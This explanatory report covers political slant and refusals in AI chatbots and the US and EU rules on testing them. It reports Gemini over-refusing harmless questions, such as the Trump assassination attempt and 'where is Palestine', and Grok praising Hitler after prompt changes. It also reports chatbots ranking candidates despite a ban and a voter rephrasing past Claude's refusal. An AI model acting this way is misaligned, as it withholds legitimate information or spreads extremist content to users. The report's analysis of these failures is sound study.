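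xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had circumvented its review process. xAI promised stricter checks on employees who edit the prompt and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on changes. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February too. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll that May, but xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

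In July the trouble came from xAI's own changes. The company had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. xAI removed the instruction and deleted posts. It later explained that a code update had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and one that described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". xAI said these instructions had made Grok echo extremist posts and that the language model itself hadn't changed.

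The instruction about tone in effect requires the model to accommodate the user. That might be harmless in a chat about football, but on a public platform some of the users it must accommodate are extremists.

xAI made the repairs quickly because it only had to change text and code. Publishing the prompts after May did not prevent the July incident, but it let outsiders read the line about political incorrectness and suspect it as a cause. A published prompt is useful only if it matches what the system sends to the model.

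### Google's rule against election questions

Google announced in December 2023 that Gemini would restrict its answers to questions about elections. In 2024 it extended the restrictions to other products, including AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Google said the reason was that people depend on it for reliable and current information, particularly about federal and state elections. Fortune (2024) reports that Gemini answered questions about the 2024 US election with "I can’t help with responses on elections and political figures right now".

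The rule also blocked questions that weren't about voting. According to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*, Gemini gave the same reply when a reporter asked about the attempt on Trump's life. A wrong answer about this major news event couldn't have made anyone miss a voting deadline.

By autumn 2026, Google had largely moved away from refusing election questions in the US and planned to supply official data instead. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as opening up to questions about the midterms. Google's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) lists polling places, registration deadlines and live results among the information the company was adding to its AI search products and the Gemini app. Some of the data came from Democracy Works,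 a nonprofit that collects it from election officials. The nonprofit's *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) says the Gemini app would get this data slightly later than Google Search.

ChatGPT uses data from the same nonprofit and vote counts from the Associated Press, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Claude shows a banner linking to the nonprofit's voting site alongside its usual answer, Tech Policy Press reports. These measures correct wrong deadlines better than a refusal does, because they give voters the correct date. They can't help with questions that have no official answer, such as which party has the better migration policy.

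In February, Google's search product replaced its written election summaries with lists of links. States United ran spot checks on other subjects on the same days and still got written summaries. The election lists averaged 9.6 links, up from 3.7 in the summaries, but didn't show which to open first. Some election summaries came back for a few days and then disappeared again, so Google may have still been adjusting the change.

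It is less clear whether Gemini blocks election questions in Brazil. Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported in September that Gemini was blocking questions about candidates and parties under a global policy. But the newspaper doesn't clearly source its quotations, and Gemini had answered such questions freely in a test in May. Google may have tightened the rule as the October election approached, or the newspaper may have described the older policy.

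### Who won in 2020?

In late October 2026, users noticed that AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but did not name the 2020 winner, directing them to the Federal Election Commission's results instead. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) quotes Google's explanation, a "technical gap". Google said that its systems check election answers against news reports or Associated Press data for recent elections and against historical records for older ones. The gap affected answers about 2020 and the 2022 Senate races. AI Mode was naming Joe Biden again by the evening of 28 October.

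Katz (2026) found in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that the Gemini app had named Biden all along. Earlier that year, Google had stated in its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan for Brazil's electoral court, that a single model, Gemini 3, ran both the app and AI Mode. If they still shared a model in October, the fault must have been in the systems around it. AI Mode's answers also varied by location. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, cites reporters who got a direct answer when they connected through Canada, France or Taiwan.

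Molloy's best guess is that the checking system broke and AI Mode declined to answer whenever it couldn't check. This fits the problem with the 2022 Senate races, which a rule designed to please Trump wouldn't explain. A broken checking system doesn't explain why the answer depended on the country, however. Molloy stresses that nobody outside Google can confirm the cause.

A paired test might have missed the problem because AI Mode refused to answer both whether Biden had won in 2020 and whether Trump had. Biden did win, so refusing both questions helped only those who deny it. The unequal treatment becomes obvious when a tester compares the responses about 2020 with those about 2016 and 2024.

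### Refusing to recommend a candidate

Brazil's electoral court banned AI services from ranking or recommending candidates in 2026, even when the user asks. *Boca de IA* (2026), a study by the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio, put about a dozen questions to each of seven chatbots in March, before the ban, and again in May. The questions included "Who should I vote for?" and which candidate was best on crime, health or the economy.

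| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | Answers that ranked candidates, May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| **Average** | **66%** | **78%** |

Only Meta AI's change is too large to attribute to chance. Claude's rise, equivalent to going from 2 answers in 12 to 6 in 11, could easily happen without any change in the model. Meta AI systematically blocked election questions in March, and the researchers suggest that the difference may be due to Meta replacing the underlying model in April. A refusal that works on one model can disappear when the company installs the next, so developers need to test refusals again after each update.

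The courts hadn't yet interpreted the ban, so the researchers counted any ranking, whatever the criterion. The 78% therefore includes answers that didn't tell people how to vote. In one, Claude declined to name the best candidate and then listed the main contenders with their standing in the polls. This is useful, although it may draw attention away from minor candidates, whom few of the chatbots mentioned.

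Users can also get around a refusal by rephrasing, so a rule that blocks only the bluntest wording mostly inconveniences people who don't know how to rephrase. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter and self-described liberal Democrat who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, so she made her question more pointed. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported on the day before the midterms that chatbots were recommending candidates.

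### Does a model refuse one side more often?

A model can refuse few requests overall and still refuse mostly those from one political side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the requests in Anthropic's paired test, or about 81 of 2,700, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those came from each side. If all 81 had come from the same side, they would have made 81 of the 1,350 pairs uneven, or 6%. Sonnet's even-handedness score was 94%, so the published figures don't rule this out, though nothing suggests it happened.

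Testers can check for uneven refusals by counting the pairs of requests in which the model refused only one. In the invented results below, a model received 1,000 pairs about immigration.

| Requests the model refused | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 970 |
| Both | 10 |
| Only the one in favour of immigration | 5 |
| Only the one in favour of restrictions | 15 |

The model refused only 40 of 2,000 requests (2%), but in 15 of the 20 pairs with a single refusal, that refusal went against the supporter of restrictions. If the model favoured neither side, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so these 20 pairs are moderate evidence of bias. The other 980 pairs add nothing to that evidence.

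Refusals can also be uneven between groups instead of parties. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent models harmful requests that targeted different groups and calculated

refusal rate = refusals / (full answers + partial refusals + refusals).

Among religions, every model refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Refusal rates were also low for Christians and atheists. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always in the top three for refusals. Refusal rates were often high for transgender people as well.

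The models should refuse all of these requests, so a higher refusal rate means more protection. The models were more willing to produce harmful text about Christians than about Muslims. Developers may have concentrated on the groups that face the most abuse, which is understandable but leaves other groups with less protection. The same sensitivity could also block harmless questions about Muslims or Mexicans, but the researchers did not test harmless requests.

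An older example involves a harmless question. 404 Media's *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine* reports that Gemini answered "where is Israel?" but told users who asked "where is Palestine?" to try Google Search. Whatever Google's rule was, it withheld basic geography about one side of a conflict.

### How a filter can be 90% right and nearly always wrong

An output filter usually relies on a classifier, a program that gives each answer a score, for example from 0 (sound) to 1 (slanted). The company sets a threshold, and the filter flags every answer that scores above it. The filter can miss a slanted answer (a false negative) or flag a sound one (a false positive). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more slanted answers through.

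Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers and 100 of them are slanted, a rate of 0.01%, which is the upper limit in OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. If an output filter catches 90% of the slanted answers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, it flags 90 slanted answers and 9,999 sound ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct.

In general, if p is the share of answers that are slanted, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of sound answers it wrongly flags, then

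share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, even a small f can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The table shows hypothetical results for three thresholds applied to the same million answers.

| Threshold | Slanted answers caught | Sound answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| High | 40 | 100 | 29% |

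Even the high threshold produces more false alarms than correct flags, and it misses most of the slanted answers.

What the company does with a flagged answer matters as much as the threshold. Blocking every answer flagged at the low threshold stops about 111 sound answers for each slanted one. That is worthwhile only if a slanted answer does more than 111 times as much harm as withholding a sound one. If human reviewers check the flagged answers instead, they have to read 10,089 answers to find 90 slanted ones. This may be reasonable for an audit, but the reviewers can't do it while users wait.

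### Checking only political answers

Most of the million answers are about recipes, homework and code, so the obvious improvement is to check only the political ones. Suppose there are 50,000 political answers, including all 100 slanted ones. If the filter still wrongly flags 1% of the sound answers it checks, it now flags 499 of the 49,900 sound answers, along with the same 90 slanted ones. The share of flags that are correct rises from 0.9% to 15%.

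This calculation is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the filter makes mistakes equally often on recipes and on politics. A balanced answer about deportation looks much more like a slanted one than a recipe does. In the worst case, all 9,999 false alarms were on political answers. Ignoring the recipes would then remove none of the false alarms, and the filter would be flagging 20% of all sound political answers. A company therefore needs to measure the filter's errors on political answers alone before deciding how well the filter works.

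The company must also first identify which answers are political, which adds another source of error. If this step finds only 95% of the slanted answers, the filter catches about 86 instead of 90.

### Filters and minorities

A filter's average error rate, like that of the Home Office's summaries, can hide a higher rate for one group. If a filter flags 6% of sound answers about migrants but only 0.4% of other sound answers, people who ask about migrants lose sound answers 15 times as often as everyone else.

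An output filter can block harmless text about a group because the words for that group also appear in insults aimed at it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a filter that removed web pages from a large training dataset if they contained any word on a banned list. It removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic writers, compared with about 6% for English associated with White writers. The filter was a crude word list, and it was applied to training text rather than a chatbot's answers. A modern classifier may do much better, but confirming that would require breaking down its errors by group and dialect.

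### Why a filter can't detect unequal treatment

An output filter checks one answer at a time, so it can't detect unequal treatment, which can be seen only by comparing answers. In the invented asylum example at the start, a Nigerian got a worse answer than a Georgian with the same case. A classifier that reads only the Nigerian's answer can't detect that difference, whatever its threshold.

A company could have the model answer each question again with the nationality changed, then compare the two answers. This at least doubles the computation, and random variation would cause false alarms unless the company ran both versions many times. With that many repetitions, the check would be an identity-swap test rather than a filter, and it makes more sense to run such a test before release and on samples of stored cases.

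Blocking answers can create unequal treatment where the model had none. If the filter blocks good answers about Nigerians more often than good answers about Georgians, Nigerians are refused help more often, even though the model wrote equally good answers for both.

### Do instructions make decisions about people fairer?

Instructions can reduce discrimination when they address the decision itself. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Language Model Discrimination in Decisions* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 2 make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about fictional people of varying age, gender and race. Without special instructions, the model tended to favour women and non-White people and disfavour older people. Telling the model, for example, that discrimination is illegal or that it should ignore demographic information reduced these differences considerably. Claude 2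 is long out of date, and an explicitly stated race is easier to ignore than a dialect or an interpreter's phrasing.

This doesn't show that an instruction to be politically neutral in conversation would have the same effect. A prompt such as Claude's covers how the model discusses immigration, not how it weighs an immigrant's evidence. Mao and Zhao's results are a reason to doubt that the effect would carry over, since GPT-3.5 stated a principle about gender but didn't apply it when choosing between applicants.

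A developer could test the connection by running an identity swap on the same asylum or court files with and without the neutral system prompt.

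## What do governments require to be tested?

US federal agencies may buy only language models that are meant to be truthful and politically neutral. The EU's AI Act focuses more on whether a system used on people is accurate and treats different groups equally. Under the US purchasing rules, an agency can buy a tool that summarises asylum interviews without seeing any bias test. In the EU, the provider of such a tool may be able to argue that the tool is exempt from the Act's strictest duties.

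### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two principles for any language model that a federal agency buys. Truth-seeking requires the model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

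The order covers only what the government buys. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

The neutrality principle forbids manipulation and intentional ideological judgments, so a left lean that a model picked up from its training text would arguably not violate it. A vendor can also meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, which makes that requirement more like a labelling rule than a ban on slant.

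The two principles can also conflict. The order counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. But a model asked why courts sentence some groups more harshly could hardly describe the research truthfully without mentioning unconscious bias, if only to explain why some researchers doubt it. The budget office later left the words "such as DEI" out of its version of the neutrality principle.

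### What a vendor has to hand over

On 11 December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, system or data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

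None of these has to contain a bias test. OMB notes that the descriptive documents often include evaluation scores, but it doesn't specify which. An agency that wants more can ask for:

- the system prompt, and what the filters block;
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics;
- scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, in several languages where necessary;
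- any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's regulations.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, objects that vendors end up evaluating their own models. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) points out that the memo doesn't require independent evaluation, and that the document xAI published for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". This is a serious objection because a vendor that chooses its own test also chooses the definition of bias. The repeat of the Washington Post's test showed that the same answers can look mostly balanced under one definition and mostly slanted under another, so a vendor could truthfully report the more flattering result.

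Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", but must do so before extending them. Hickok calls this a massive loophole, since most of the large developers already had contracts. For example, xAI's 18-month agreement to supply Grok dates from September 2025, so it runs until about March 2027. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

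### How agencies applied the order in 2026

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes beyond the minimum. Its contract clause, issued in May, requires vendors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible. They must check again every year and provide a summary of the results if the department asks. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The clause doesn't cover the contractors that manage and operate the department's sites.

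The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, changed its mind about how strict to be.

| Version of the GSA clause | What the contractor owes |
|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles |
| June 2026 draft | A model that follows the principles |
| Final version, in effect since 19 October | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual, objective and open about uncertainty |

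According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, bias was the one area where GSA's June draft was stricter than its March draft. NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump's Proposed 'Woke' AI Ban* reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the June version infeasible because language models are probabilistic and nobody can guarantee their accuracy. This is a good argument against requiring a model that never errs, but the government could still require a measured error rate. The Department of Energy avoids the problem by telling its staff to put minimum accuracy thresholds into contracts.

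The final clause also dropped the ban on building in partisan judgments. The remaining text, quoted by Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, lets the government run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The clause applies where a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), so it would cover an interview summariser bought under a GSA contract.

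The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates for its own contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House's rules is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

### Protection from hidden slant, or power to define it?

Supporters of the order argue that a government shouldn't pay for a model whose developer has quietly decided what users ought to believe. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, told NOTUS that the question is whether a model gives users the same information a textbook would, or information shaped to lead them to a conclusion. He dismissed the companies' complaints about vagueness but conceded that the government needs to work out how to enforce neutrality.

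The autocomplete experiments described earlier support the concern, but they also cast doubt on disclosure as the remedy, because warning participants didn't protect them. A system prompt disclosed to a purchasing office is even less visible to users than a warning.

Critics argue that the order gives whoever holds office the power to decide what counts as neutral. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, asked NOTUS how a contract can enforce truth when people's politics affect what they believe to be true. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on AI policy for the Biden administration, thinks the order's vagueness is deliberate and lets the government control companies. The June draft made that power more threatening. The government could test a model without revealing how, and a contractor whose model failed could have to pay to remove the system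 and face claims of defrauding the government.

The final clause leaves less room for abuse than the drafts did. It caps a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the order concerned. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had opposed the drafts, calls it a better balance (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). But the clause still doesn't define "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that an agency could reject a vendor by labelling content it dislikes as ideological.

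The administration's treatment of two companies partly supports this worry. Hickok's organisation and others told OMB that Grok breaks the neutrality rule, citing its posts about "white genocide" and the Holocaust, but agencies kept expanding their use of it. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not slanted answers. This doesn't prove that agencies apply the rule selectively, because the version of Grok they use may behave differently from the public one. Published test methods and results for both companies' models would help outsiders tell whether agencies are enforcing the rule fairly.

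### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a different approach. It regulates systems by what they are for, whether a public body or a company uses them, and has a list of high-risk uses in its Annex III. In migration, asylum and border control, the list covers four kinds of system used by or for public authorities:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- systems that assess the security, health or irregular-migration risk a person poses;
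- systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence;
- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except for checking travel documents.

In the administration of justice, a system is high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. A model that suggested sentences to a judge, as in the JudiFair tests, would qualify. A research tool that only lawyers use would not, regardless of how often it invented precedents. The Act's introductory text also excludes purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments.

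A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Article 6 gives four grounds for this exemption. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories, or improve work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter. It may detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgment. It may also do a preparatory task, and the Act's examples include indexing, searching, processing text and translating documents. A system on the list that profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their reliability, is always high-risk.

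The provider is the first to judge whether its system is exempt. If it decides that the system is, it has to document its reasons and, under the Act as adopted, register the system, but it doesn't have to measure errors.

### What a high-risk system's provider and user must examine

| Duty | Who | What they have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Provider | Whether the data represents the people concerned, and whether it contains biases that could lead to illegal discrimination |
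| Accuracy | Provider | How accurate the system is, including for specific groups where appropriate |
| Oversight | Provider and public authority | Whether staff can understand, question and override the output, and whether they trust it too much |
| Rights assessment | Public authority | Which groups the system could harm, how, and what to do if it does |

Identity swaps and counts of errors by nationality measure something close to what these duties require. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and doesn't set a pass mark, so a provider could report that its tool makes three times as many errors for one group as for another and still argue that its accuracy is appropriate. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details.

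The duties cover political opinion only as a characteristic of the person affected, so they don't require testing a model's political stance. A tool could be discriminating illegally if it wrote worse summaries for supporters of an opposition party, but might not be if it used the vocabulary of immigration restrictionists for everybody.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards weren't ready, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. On that timetable, no asylum or court tool has to meet the duties yet. The delay depends on an amending law, so providers can confirm the date in the current consolidated text of the Act. Under the original text, public authorities' existing systems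 have until August 2030 unless their design changes significantly.

### One asylum summary under both sets of rules

Suppose an agency buys a tool that summarises asylum interviews, and 9% of its summaries omit or distort an important fact. The rate is 6% for three quarters of applicants and 18% for the rest, whose language the tool transcribes badly. Some summaries also replace the applicant's words "crossed the border to ask for protection" with "entered illegally".

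| Failure | US purchasing rules | EU, if high-risk | EU, if exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of summaries are flawed | General documents on the model; more if the agency asks | Provider must measure accuracy | No duty to measure |
| One group gets three times as many flaws | Only if the agency asks, as the Department of Energy does | Provider must look for bias and report accuracy by group where appropriate | No duty to measure |
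| Loaded wording | Covered by the neutrality principle; tests only if the agency asks | Only if it could lead to discrimination or harm rights | No duty to measure |
| Officials rely too much on the summary | Not covered by the principles | Provider and authority must address it | No duty to address it |

The last column describes the AI Act alone, since data protection and discrimination law apply to exempt tools too.

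In the US, OMB suggests that agencies may need extra evidence for models the public uses. The summariser is internal, so an agency could ask for only the minimum, even though a mistake could send someone back to danger. Asking for political paired prompts wouldn't reveal the main problem either, because a model can write equally good essays for and against immigration and still summarise a poorly transcribed interview badly.

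Other US rules could fill this gap. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers agencies' own use of AI, and requires them to test a high-impact system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. The Department of Energy's letter defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. An agency could argue that the summary is not high-impact because the transcript is the principal basis and the summary is only an aid.

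An EU provider could make much the same argument, because the Act gives text processing as an example of a preparatory task and summarising is a way of processing text. But a summary also selects the facts that an official sees first, and omitting a beating or a threat could change the decision. The exemption is hard to justify unless officials read the whole transcript anyway, and even then someone would need to check that they do. Whether anyone discovers the 18% may depend more on whether summarising is classified as preparatory than on the details of the accuracy rules.

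A company that sells the same tool in the EU and the US may also face conflicting pressures. To satisfy the EU, it would test for differences between ethnic groups and correct them. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, written about the clause's March draft, warned that the US government might treat demographic bias testing as prohibited ideological content. The final clause makes this less likely, and the Department of Energy requires such testing. But OMB's memo still lets agencies ask which changes a vendor made to satisfy foreign regulators.

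The AI Act can give applicants more rights than the US order does. If the tool is high-risk under the Act, the authority has to tell applicants that it uses the tool, which British barristers criticised the Home Office for not doing. Applicants can also ask for an explanation of the tool's role in a decision that harms them. The US order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so an asylum seeker couldn't rely on it to challenge a false or slanted summary.
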